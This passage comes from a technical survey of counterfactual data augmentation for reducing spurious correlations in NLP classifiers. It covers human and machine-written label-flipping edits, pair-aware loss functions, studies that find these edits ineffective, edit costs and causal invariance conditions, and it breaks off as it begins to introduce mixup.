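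The failure rates are also higher than they would be on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. People were right 91% of the time on the original questions, but nobody tested them on the variants or tested them repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

Kelly and colleagues cite other tests from 2026 that apply similar methods to different material. JaggedBench varies harder problems, and ObviousBench measures consistency over repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues also cite a study of AI agents by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that consistency between runs and robustness to altered inputs had improved more slowly than accuracy.

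## Writing counterfactual examples and training on them

When tests confirm that a model relies on a cue, the most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Edits that flip a text's label can do this even if no one has identified the cue. Suppose the word "free" appears in 80 negative and 20 positive reviews of e-books. An editor writes one flipped copy of each review but keeps the word "free", so a review that called a free book boring now calls it interesting. With the copies added, "free" appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews.

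| Reviews containing "free" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 | 20 |
| Flipped copies | 20 | 80 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 |

Of the original reviews containing "free", 80% are negative. In the combined set, 50% are, so the word no longer helps predict the label. "Boring" still helps predict it, because the edits removed that word from the flipped copies.

The same arithmetic applies to every feature or combination of features that the editor left unchanged, because each copy shares them with its original. This is a large advantage over balancing by sampling. In Zhang and colleagues' logic problems, for example, balancing the labels by sampling for one combination of three features would have required about 55 times as much data.

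The labels balance fully only if every example gets a flipped copy. If the editor writes copies for only half of the reviews in each column, the totals are 90 negative and 60 positive, so 60% of the reviews containing "free" are still negative.

### Edits written by people

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write the copies. They drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDB, half of them positive, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection. Two workers separately edited each review to flip its label. The researchers read all the edits, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each review. This produced 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it, and the whole study cost $10,778.

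Besides swapping adjectives, some workers put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, and one changed a setting that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". When two workers edited the same review, on average they both changed only about a quarter of the positions that at least one of them changed.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent of two classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) that counts words and a fine-tuned BERT.

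| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

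The SVM trained on originals did no better than chance on edited reviews, and the one trained on edits did little better on originals. Training on both fixed most of the problem but lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points, compared with training on the same number of originals. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" had been among the SVM's strongest features, but they lost their influence because workers had seldom changed them.

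In the last row, only about 9% of the originals have edited copies, so a cue that was 80% negative would still be 75% negative. The SVM's accuracy on edited reviews was accordingly 11 points lower than when every original had a copy. BERT lost only about one point, so it made much better use of a few edits.

A model could score well on the edited test by learning the editors' habits, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources provides a fairer test. Replacing half of 3,400 original training reviews with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. However, later independent tests often found little or no benefit.

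For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues started with 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. Workers rewrote each hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels, and left the premise unchanged. They also rewrote each premise twice in the same way and left the hypothesis unchanged. Three other workers checked the label of every new pair. After the researchers discarded about 9% of the data, the training set had 1,666 original pairs and four edited versions of each. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

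| Training pairs | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,600 edits | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Both (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Edited premises were the hardest test for models trained on originals, and training on the combined set helped most on that test. The best-known cues in SNLI are in the hypothesis, which a premise edit leaves unchanged while changing the label. A hypothesis edit may remove the cue, as when "The man has no glasses" becomes "The man wears glasses".

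Results from a hypothesis-only classifier confirm this. When trained on all of SNLI, it scored 69.0% on the original test but 15.4% on edited premises, far below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. Editing the premise had changed the correct label for each hypothesis, so the classifier was wrong whenever it predicted the original label. When trained on the combined set, it scored 44.0% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of original examples. It still beat always choosing the most common label, mainly because the combined set included original examples. A classifier trained only on the edited examples scored 32.4%, slightly worse than always choosing the most common label.

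### Antonyms, Polyjuice and DISCO

The cost of human edits led researchers to automate them. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, used a dictionary of antonyms. The difficulty is deciding which words to replace, since a program that replaced "free" would destroy the balance it was meant to create. Their method has four steps:

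1. Train a word-counting classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each word, search for a sentence with the opposite label that is nearly identical apart from having another listed word. "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book", so "amazing" probably determines the label.
3. Keep the words whose best match has a similarity above 0.95, measured with BERT's representations of the remaining text.
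4. Replace every such word in a training text with an antonym whose weight has the opposite sign, and reverse the label.

The search found 32 words in the film reviews, and human annotators judged that 27 of them really do determine sentiment. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a logistic regression classifier on full-length film reviews. The edited test reviews are the ones people wrote for Kaushik and colleagues.

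| Copies added to the originals | Original test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonyms of the words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonyms of 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Edits written by people | 81.8 | 86.9 |

Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on original reviews to the loss of spurious correlations that still held there. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the human edits also removed such correlations without lowering accuracy on the originals. Faulty copies probably account for much of the drop, since the program replaces words regardless of context and can produce odd text such as "The whole movie consists of pleasant dialogue". On Kindle book reviews, the longer list of words raised accuracy on edited texts from 51.4% to 72.0% but lowered it on originals from 88.8% to 75.2%.

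In 2021, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Polyjuice, which uses a language model to generate edits. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of original and edited sentences from several existing datasets, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). A user supplies a sentence and a code for the type of edit, and can choose where the edit goes by replacing a phrase with a blank. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types: negation, changes of quantity, word replacement, rewriting a phrase with a new meaning, insertion, deletion, restructuring and shuffling.

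Polyjuice can change a sentence in many ways, but it does not target a particular label. *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that inserting a negation may turn entailment into either contradiction or neutral, so people still have to label the output. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that the generator needs existing pairs to learn from, which many tasks lack. The output can also be malformed. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) generated 16 candidates for each text, retried up to five times if none was valid, and removed leftover placeholder words from some of the results.

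Larger language models made it practical to request a specific label. DISCO (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to write edits for natural language inference and a second model to filter them. In a comparison in *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), training RoBERTa-large with DISCO's data raised accuracy on human-edited pairs from 69.9% to 78.7%. But it lowered accuracy on SNLI from 87.5% to 79.8%, and on the "hard" part of MNLI, where the hypothesis alone is not enough to determine the label, from 73.6% to 68.0%. Bae and colleagues were testing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune DISCO carefully. Still, the pattern resembles the one for antonyms, with a gain on edited text and a loss elsewhere.

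### A language-model pipeline step by step

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, built a single pipeline for SNLI that detects cues, generates and checks counterfactual examples, and trains the classifier. The classifier, ELECTRA-Small, scored 89.4% on SNLI's validation set after ordinary training and 61.6% when trained on hypotheses alone.

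The pipeline first ranks bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words, by how strongly they signal a label:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l|w) / P(l)]

The second factor is the pointwise mutual information between bigram w and label l. The first factor favours bigrams that occur often with the label, and its logarithm keeps very common ones from dominating. With the plain count instead of the logarithm, the top bigram for contradiction was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences were in contradictions. With the logarithm, "nobody is" came first, and all 1,784 of its occurrences were in contradictions. Román Jaimes took the top 20 bigrams and drew 14,631 training pairs that contained them.

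GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then edited each premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. The edits changed entailment to contradiction and vice versa, and changed half of the neutral pairs to entailment and half to contradiction. In one example, the premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside". The edit moves the trampoline indoors.

Next, GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each edit was small, natural and correctly labelled. The pipeline discarded any edit that either model rejected. The judging was not fully independent, because one of the two models had also generated the edits. Both models were also instructed to assume that anything the premise does not mention is absent from the scene. A hypothesis that adds a dog is a contradiction under that rule, but many readers would call it neutral.

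The last step is to train the ELECTRA model further. Training only on the 14,631 originals and their copies risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it adapts to new data. Román Jaimes therefore added 29,262 random SNLI pairs, as many as the originals and copies combined, and drew a new sample for each of the three passes through the data. The learning rate was one-fiftieth of the original.

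The contrast test in the table consists of 468 validation pairs and their edited copies. Consistency again requires the model to get both versions right. All figures are percentages.

| Further training | SNLI | Contrast test | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Originals and copies only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Originals, copies and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

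The fresh samples recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on the contrast test. But forgetting may not be the only reason accuracy fell. The pipeline never produces a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the originals and copies are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model trained on them will tend to predict neutral too rarely. Mixing in SNLI samples raises the neutral share to a quarter, which would help even if the model had forgotten nothing.

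The pipeline also leaves part of each cue in place. After editing, "nobody is" occurs equally often with contradiction and entailment. Román Jaimes describes this as chance level, but the task has three labels, and the phrase still rules out neutral. Removing the cue completely would take two edited copies of each pair, one for each of the other labels, as in Kaushik and colleagues' data.

With 468 cases, the improvement in consistency is far too large to be sampling error. How far it carries over to other tests is unknown, because the same pipeline produced the training and test edits. A model could have learned how GPT-5-mini edits a caption, or that an edited caption is never neutral.

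### How the pairs enter the loss

The simplest way to use the copies is to add them to the training set, shuffle everything and minimise the average loss as usual. This discards the information about which copy belongs to which original. It also limits what the model learns from each pair, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, show with a small classifier:

f(x) = σ(w_r x_r + w_c x_c)

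Here x_r is the feature the editor revised, x_c is a feature that stayed constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. At the start of training, both versions get a probability of 0.5. The original, with label 1, pushes the weight w_c by 0.5x_c, and the copy, with label 0, pushes it by −0.5x_c, so the two cancel. The pushes on w_r add up because the edit reversed the sign of x_r. The cancellation is what the editor wanted if x_c is a cue, but it also happens if x_c is real evidence that the editor had no need to change.

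Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, keep the pairs together and use the direction of the edit. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the vectors that represent an original and its copy. The difference xⱼ − xᵢ is the direction in which the label changes. The gradient g of the model's output at xᵢ is the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. Gradient supervision adds a penalty for the angle between them:

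L_GS = 1 − g·(xⱼ − xᵢ) / (‖g‖ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

Suppose that a representation has two dimensions, one for the reviewer's opinion and one for the actor's name, and that the edit changes only the opinion. A model equally sensitive to both has a gradient at 45 degrees to the edit and a penalty of 0.29. A model sensitive only to the opinion has a penalty of zero.

In Teney and colleagues' experiments with small models, adding the edits to the training data raised accuracy on edited film reviews from 55.3% to 88.7%, and gradient supervision raised it to 91.2%. Models trained on the original SNLI examples scored 46.0% on MultiNLI. Adding the edits reduced this to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%. When the researchers paired texts at random, the sentiment model's accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit depended on the real pairs.

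Contrastive losses use the pairs differently, by controlling which texts have similar representations. Bae and colleagues' method, SALAD, works with triplets made up of an original x, a label-preserving variant x⁺ and a label-flipped copy x⁻. For one triplet, the loss is

L_CL = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α)

where d is the distance between the model's representations of two texts and α is a margin. The loss is zero once the flipped copy is farther from the original than the variant is, by at least α. With distances of 0.3 to the variant and 0.5 to the copy, and a margin of 0.4, the loss is 0.2. Training can lower it by pulling the variant closer or pushing the copy away. The full objective is (1 − λ)L_CE + λL_CL, where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets the balance.

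SALAD uses GPT-4o-mini to write copies of the training examples with flipped labels. A program makes separate, label-preserving variants by masking random words of types that matter little to the label, such as pronouns and determiners. It identifies these types by deleting each part of speech from the data in turn and checking whether accuracy drops. Nouns count as important, so the program never masks an actor's name. If a model relies on the name to predict the label, only the flipped copies can weaken that correlation, and only if GPT-4o-mini keeps the name.

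SALAD raised RoBERTa-large's average accuracy on four sets of reviews and posts from other sources to 92.2%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training and 88.9% with human edits added. It raised accuracy on human-edited inference pairs from 69.9% to 80.9%, but its 74.5% on the hard part of MNLI was less than a point above ordinary training. The loss and the variants mattered more than the quality of the edits. Adding GPT-written copies without the loss or the variants gave only 89.6% on the four sets and 68.8% on hard MNLI.

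Qiu and colleagues' PairCFR puts each original in the same training batch as its edited copies. A contrastive loss then pulls together texts with the same label and pushes the original away from every text with a different label, including its own edited copies. The other texts differ from the original in many ways, so this loss encourages the model to use features that the editor did not change. The table compares the main ways of using human edits, with equal amounts of training data. It gives average accuracy in per cent on four other sentiment datasets and five out-of-distribution inference tests, over at least seven runs.

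| Training | BERT, sentiment | BERT, inference | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Edits added | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| Edits with gradient supervision | 86.6 | 54.2 | 88.1 | 65.1 |
| Contrastive loss without edits | 85.8 | 52.4 | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Contrastive loss with edits (PairCFR) | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

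Simply adding counterfactuals to the training data changed accuracy by less than a point in every column, while PairCFR raised it by 2.1 to 3.2 points. For RoBERTa, the contrastive loss produced most of that gain even when machine-translated paraphrases replaced the counterfactuals. For BERT, the loss had almost no effect without the counterfactuals.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a contrastive loss without writing new text. In "The salads at Carl are so disgusting", masking "Carl" should barely change the representation, while masking "disgusting" should change it a lot. Other methods build counterfactuals from the network's internal representations.

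Cheng and colleagues decide which words matter by estimating each word's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. A difference in probability can understate a word's importance when other words express the same opinion. If a review has a 90% chance of being positive without "excellent" and a 99% chance with it, the difference is only 0.09. The probability of sufficiency divides this difference by 0.10, the chance that the review isn't positive without the word, which gives 0.9. The probability of necessity divides it by 0.99, the chance that the review is positive with the word, and stays at about 0.09 because the other praise would have been enough. Cheng and colleagues give the two probabilities equal weight and treat the top 20% of candidate words as determining the label.

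Models were trained on one of three sentiment datasets and tested on another. Averaged over the six train-test pairs, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training by 2.4 points for BERT, 1.7 for RoBERTa and 1.8 for ALBERT. The calculation assumes that a word always pushes sentiment in the same direction, which is not true when the word is negated.

### Checking generated edits

No single check catches every fault in a set of edits. A generator assigns the new label whether or not its edit succeeded, so a count of cues and labels can look balanced even if every edit failed. In that case, each opinion would appear with both labels and the model would learn nothing from it. Relabelling the texts would reveal this fault but would miss an edit that flipped the label and also removed the cue. For example, if editors dropped the word "free" from half of their copies, it would remain in 90 negative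 and 60 positive reviews.

Unnatural text does the most harm when it appears more often with some labels than others, because the unnaturalness then becomes a new cue for the label. The table lists the main faults. Two of its examples come from attempts to make a negative review positive. The original review began "Long, boring, blasphemous" and ended with relief at seeing the credits.

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
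|---|---|---|
| Label not flipped | CORE, a generator that combines retrieval with GPT-3, wrote "I don't know why I hate this movie so much" | People who see only the new text choose a different label from the assigned one. Accuracy on original test data may fall. |
| Cue altered as well | A GPT model changed "Long" to "Short" and the ending credits to the beginning credits | A word-by-word comparison finds changes that the new label did not require. The cue still predicts the label in the combined data. |
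| Unnatural text | Polyjuice left placeholder words in its output | Readers notice errors, and a classifier can tell edits from originals. |
| Low diversity | Antonym substitution uses the same few replacements throughout | A few inserted words account for most edits. Accuracy rises on edits of the same kind but not on those from another source. |

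## When counterfactual examples help and when they do not

Even a faultless set of edits may not be worth making, because the same effort could have produced new examples. The fair comparison is therefore with an equal number of unedited examples, and the results of that comparison for natural language inference are mostly negative.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They repeated the training 20 times with different seeds and settings, drew five samples of ordinary pairs, and tested the models on MNLI. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals raised accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well.

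On one test, models trained with the edits scored lower than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label.

The edited set also contained less varied language. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in it, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. This is unavoidable when each copy repeats most of its original.

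### Label-relevant content that nobody edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that counterfactual examples can fail to help because label-flipping edits teach a model to ignore whatever the editors leave unchanged, which can include content relevant to the label.

Suppose 100 reviewers recommend a film and 100 do not. Each writes "I recommend it" or "I do not recommend it" and also calls the film gripping or dull. An editor flips every review's label with the quickest edit, adding or deleting "do not". The table shows how many negative and then positive reviews contain each feature.

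| Feature | Originals | Flipped copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "do not recommend" | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| "dull" | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| Actor's name | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |

The edits have neutralised the actor's name, as intended, but also the word "dull". A classifier that weighs words by these counts now ignores both. If a new review calls the film dull and gives no explicit verdict, the classifier does no better than chance, whereas one trained only on the originals would be right about nine times in ten.

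Joshi and He analyse the same problem in a linear regression where the cue is as informative as all the label-relevant features combined. Let m be the share of the label-relevant signal that the edited features carry. The test data have no link between cue and label, and the error is the mean squared difference from an ideal model that ignores the cue. Without edits, this error is 1/6. With edits, it is

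1/2 − m/(1 + m)

If the edits cover everything, m is 1 and the error is zero. If they cover a fifth of the signal, the error is 1/3, twice what it would be with no edits at all. The break-even point is m = 1/2. (The paper gives a threshold of about 0.77, but its stated assumptions lead to one half.)

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs as the baseline.

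| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

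Training on insertions worked well for other insertions but lowered performance on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because they include many kinds of change.

The problem was smaller on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Training with word replacements gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on all five types tested. Only 7% of the training set were edits, so the model could still learn from the remaining questions about features that the edits did not change.

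The variety of counterfactual edits mattered more than their number. With the SNLI training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. When they instead added more edits from the same collection, the advantage over ordinary pairs disappeared at about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model. Human edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa's more extensive pre-training may have let it learn from rare features in the ordinary pairs that the edits did not cover.

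Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and add two training constraints to counter it. The follow-up, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), reports that the constraints improve out-of-distribution performance by 1.0% to 5.9%. Qiu and colleagues' contrastive loss addresses the same weakness.

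### Edits that strengthen a cue

Label-flipped copies balance only the features that editors leave unchanged. A worker who has to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction may insert "not", the same habit that created the negation cue in SNLI. Joshi and He found that a larger share of the hypotheses with negation words were contradictions after editing than before.

Models trained with counterfactual edits learned a stronger association between negation and contradiction. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training with the edits. On the "false is not true" test, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Editing only the premise avoids the negation problem.

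### Why edits worked for sentiment

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) defends the method with a causal model and a large set of experiments. In the model, the reviewer's opinion determines the label, and the film's genre is correlated with the opinion but has no effect on the label. If the opinion is measured perfectly, a regression gives genre a weight of zero. But a real network extracts the opinion from the text imperfectly, which acts like measurement noise.

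If every other source of variation has variance 1, every causal effect has size 1 and the noise has variance v, the weights are

opinion: 3/(3 + 2v)  genre: v/(3 + 2v)

At v = 3, both are 1/3. Genre is now useful because it helps fill in what the model failed to extract from the text. Flipping the opinion while keeping the genre breaks the correlation between them, so the model gives genre no weight even if the noise remains.

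If editors change the words that determine a review's sentiment, then replacing those words with random ones in the training data should reduce accuracy most on reviews from other sources, where the model can't rely on other cues it learned in training. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with a word-counting SVM trained on 1,700 film reviews. When they replaced the words that editors had changed, the SVM lost about 11 points on IMDB and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced the other words instead, it lost about 10 points on IMDB but gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's results matched the prediction only in part, because it lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced but also lost 13.6 when the other words were.

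These experiments show that editors change words that matter, which Joshi and He do not dispute. But noise tests do not show whether editors change *enough* of the words that matter.

On sentiment, edits did beat an equal number of new examples, which is a better reply to the negative results. Kaushik and colleagues found this again in their later tests, where BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon reviews, 10.2 on Twitter posts and 2.3 on Yelp reviews. The tasks probably differ because a long review expresses its opinion in several places, so an editor has to change several things to reverse it, while one word is often enough to reverse a short hypothesis.

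### What an edit may cost

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, treat the choice between edits and new examples as a budget problem. Let a new question cost 1 and an edit cost r. A cluster of c questions, made up of one new question and c − 1 edits of it, costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so a budget b pays for

b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

clusters. With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, edits at a third of the price give 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. At full price, they give 375 clusters and the same 1,500 questions that the budget would buy without edits.

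Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on BoolQ questions under these budgets. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question, the edited data made the model 9% more robust on a contrast set and 4.5% better on questions from another dataset. That other dataset had only 260 test questions, so the 4.5% gain is about ten questions. When an edit cost as much as a new question, models trained on either kind of data performed about the same.

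Whether edits are worth collecting depends on how much they cost compared with new examples. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost $0.60. Huang and colleagues cite a textual entailment study in which edits took workers about as long as writing new examples. If edits cost as much as new examples, they have no advantage unless new examples are impossible to get, as with rare diseases or languages with few speakers.

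### Which counterfactuals the causal structure calls for

If a cue is known and recorded, training can target it directly, and the right way to do so depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues show that a model which never responds to an irrelevant attribute must satisfy a statistical condition that researchers can check without any counterfactuals. With f(X) for the model's output, Z for the attribute, Y for the label and ⟂ for "is independent of", the two main cases are:

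- label causes text: f(X) ⟂ Z | Y
- text causes label, with a confounder: f(X) ⟂ Z

The first case covers film reviews, where the reviewer's rating shapes the text. Suppose that 80% of romance reviews and 20% of horror reviews are favourable. A perfect classifier will predict "favourable" four times as often for romance. A penalty on any difference in predictions between genres would penalize these correct predictions, so it must compare romance and horror reviews with the same rating.

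Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful is an example of the second case, because readers vote after reading. Suppose that detail makes a review helpful, and that book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. A model that scores reviews only on detail gives positive and negative reviews the same scores on average. But among reviews with many votes, a vague one is probably about a book, and therefore probably positive. So even this ideal model's scores differ by sentiment within the helpful group, and comparing reviews with the same label would wrongly penalize it. If the association comes from selection instead of confounding, and the attribute gives no further information about the label, comparing reviews with the same label is correct again.

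Veitch and colleagues add a regulariser that penalises differences between the model's outputs for the two values of Z, either overall or within each label. In MNLI, workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, so the label came first. As the theory predicts, the within-label penalty substantially improved worst-group accuracy for groups defined by label and negation, while the overall penalty gave no improvement. On product reviews where the label also came first, the overall penalty made BERT more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

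Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because they compare groups of texts. Label-preserving pairs are a stricter test because they compare the same text with and without the cue, but it is hard to know what the other version of the text would have been.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, study this difficulty in hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to treat a caregiver's writing style as a sign of disease. Their remedy is to estimate how another caregiver would have written each note. But if a language model simply imitates a caregiver who mostly treats patients with high blood pressure, it may treat blood-pressure readings as part of the style and add false ones.

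Their method, CATO, therefore uses medical records to find a comparable patient. In vector form, the estimate for patient i and a new caregiver is

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ,before + (xⱼ − xⱼ,before)

where j is a patient with similar medication and laboratory results and the same first caregiver, whose discharge summary the new caregiver wrote. "Before" marks the earlier progress note. The calculation assumes that the change of caregiver would have affected both patients' notes in the same way. On notes from other hospitals, CATO raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

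Feder and colleagues also explain why counterfactuals can work better than reweighting, which gives rare combinations of cue and label more influence on the training loss. If a cue agrees with the label in 9,500 of 10,000 balanced examples, reweighting gives each of the 500 exceptions a weight of 10 and every other example a weight of about 0.53. The resulting estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,900 equally weighted examples. Accurate counterfactuals avoid this loss of precision, but any inaccuracy in them adds to the error.

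Feder and colleagues compared the options on restaurant reviews, after creating a correlation of 0.72 between mentioning the food and the rating in the training data. The last column gives accuracy when that correlation changes.

| Training | Original data, no added correlation | Correlation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model, no causal guidance | 80% | 62% |
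| Rewrites in the style of matched reviews (CATO) | 84% | 75% |

The language model helped only when the researchers told it which attribute to change and gave it suitable reviews to imitate. Without that guidance, its reviews made the results slightly worse.

### Edits by larger language models

A large language model can easily vary its edits, so it might solve the coverage problem. Some earlier evidence is encouraging. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that machine edits that changed more than the minimum beat human edits on most out-of-distribution sentiment tests. But adding more edits did not always help in *CREST* (2023). Valid machine edits equal to 4% of the IMDB data improved results on every out-of-distribution set, but performance began to fall at 85%.

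Recent results are mixed. *CoBA* (2025) has a language model break a text into semantic triples before changing it, so that one procedure can address several spurious cues. It reports gains both in and out of distribution. Bae and colleagues found that training on edits written by GPT improved models' performance on human-edited pairs, which also suggests that the models learned more than the habits of a single editor.

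Prompts can also narrow the range of edits again. Román Jaimes, for example, told GPT-5-mini to change only the subject, action or setting of a premise.

Greater variety does not help if the labels are wrong. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Truth or Twist?*, 2025) asked 90 people to label edits by five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. People agreed that the label had changed in every sampled SNLI edit, but in only 42% to 73% of sentiment edits, depending on the model and prompting method. Even the best automatic judges' estimates of the success rate differed from people's by an average of 22.8 points. The researchers conclude that a fully automatic pipeline is not good enough.

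Two studies from 2026 show that results depend on the quality of the edits and the size of the dataset. In *Macro* (2026), adding counterfactuals from one generator lowered accuracy on two classification datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only the paper's own method improved both. These were ordinary tests, so they don't measure robustness to a changed cue. In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on question answering. GPT-4o-mini rewrote passages to support a different answer, and a filter removed rewrites that the larger model did not follow. With 32 pairs, this raised the T5 models' exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA by an average of 8.8 points, compared with training on the same total number of unedited examples.

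Kehelella and Dutta note that few researchers have used counterfactuals to fine-tune large language models. None of these recent studies repeats Joshi and He's test by fixing the amount of data and holding out whole types of edit. Language models have made varied edits easy to produce, but it is still unproven that these edits cover enough of the content relevant to the label.

### When to choose this remedy

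Label-flipping edits are a good choice when there are fewer than about 2,000 training examples, an edit costs at most about 60% as much as a new example, and the editors change the label in many different ways. Long opinionated texts are better suited to these edits than single sentences. For a large natural language inference dataset and a well pre-trained model, the evidence favours spending the money on ordinary examples from more varied sources.

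Label-preserving counterfactuals are more promising when the cue is known and recorded in the data, and when someone understands how it came to be associated with the label. People should check a sample of the new labels. Comparison with a control model trained on the same number of unedited examples will show whether the edits themselves helped. The test should include types of edit that are absent from the training data.

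## Counterfactual adversarial training on internal representations

Wang and colleagues proposed counterfactual adversarial training (CAT) in 2021. It avoids written edits, which cost money, need checking and may leave much of the label-relevant content untouched. CAT blends the network's internal representation of one training example with that of another, then uses the blend to set the original example's weight in the loss. It requires no extra data and no knowledge of what the cue is.

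### Mixing two examples

CAT adapts a technique called mixup, which *mixup* (2017) presents as an extension of empirical risk minimisation. Mixup creates an artificial training example between two real ones:

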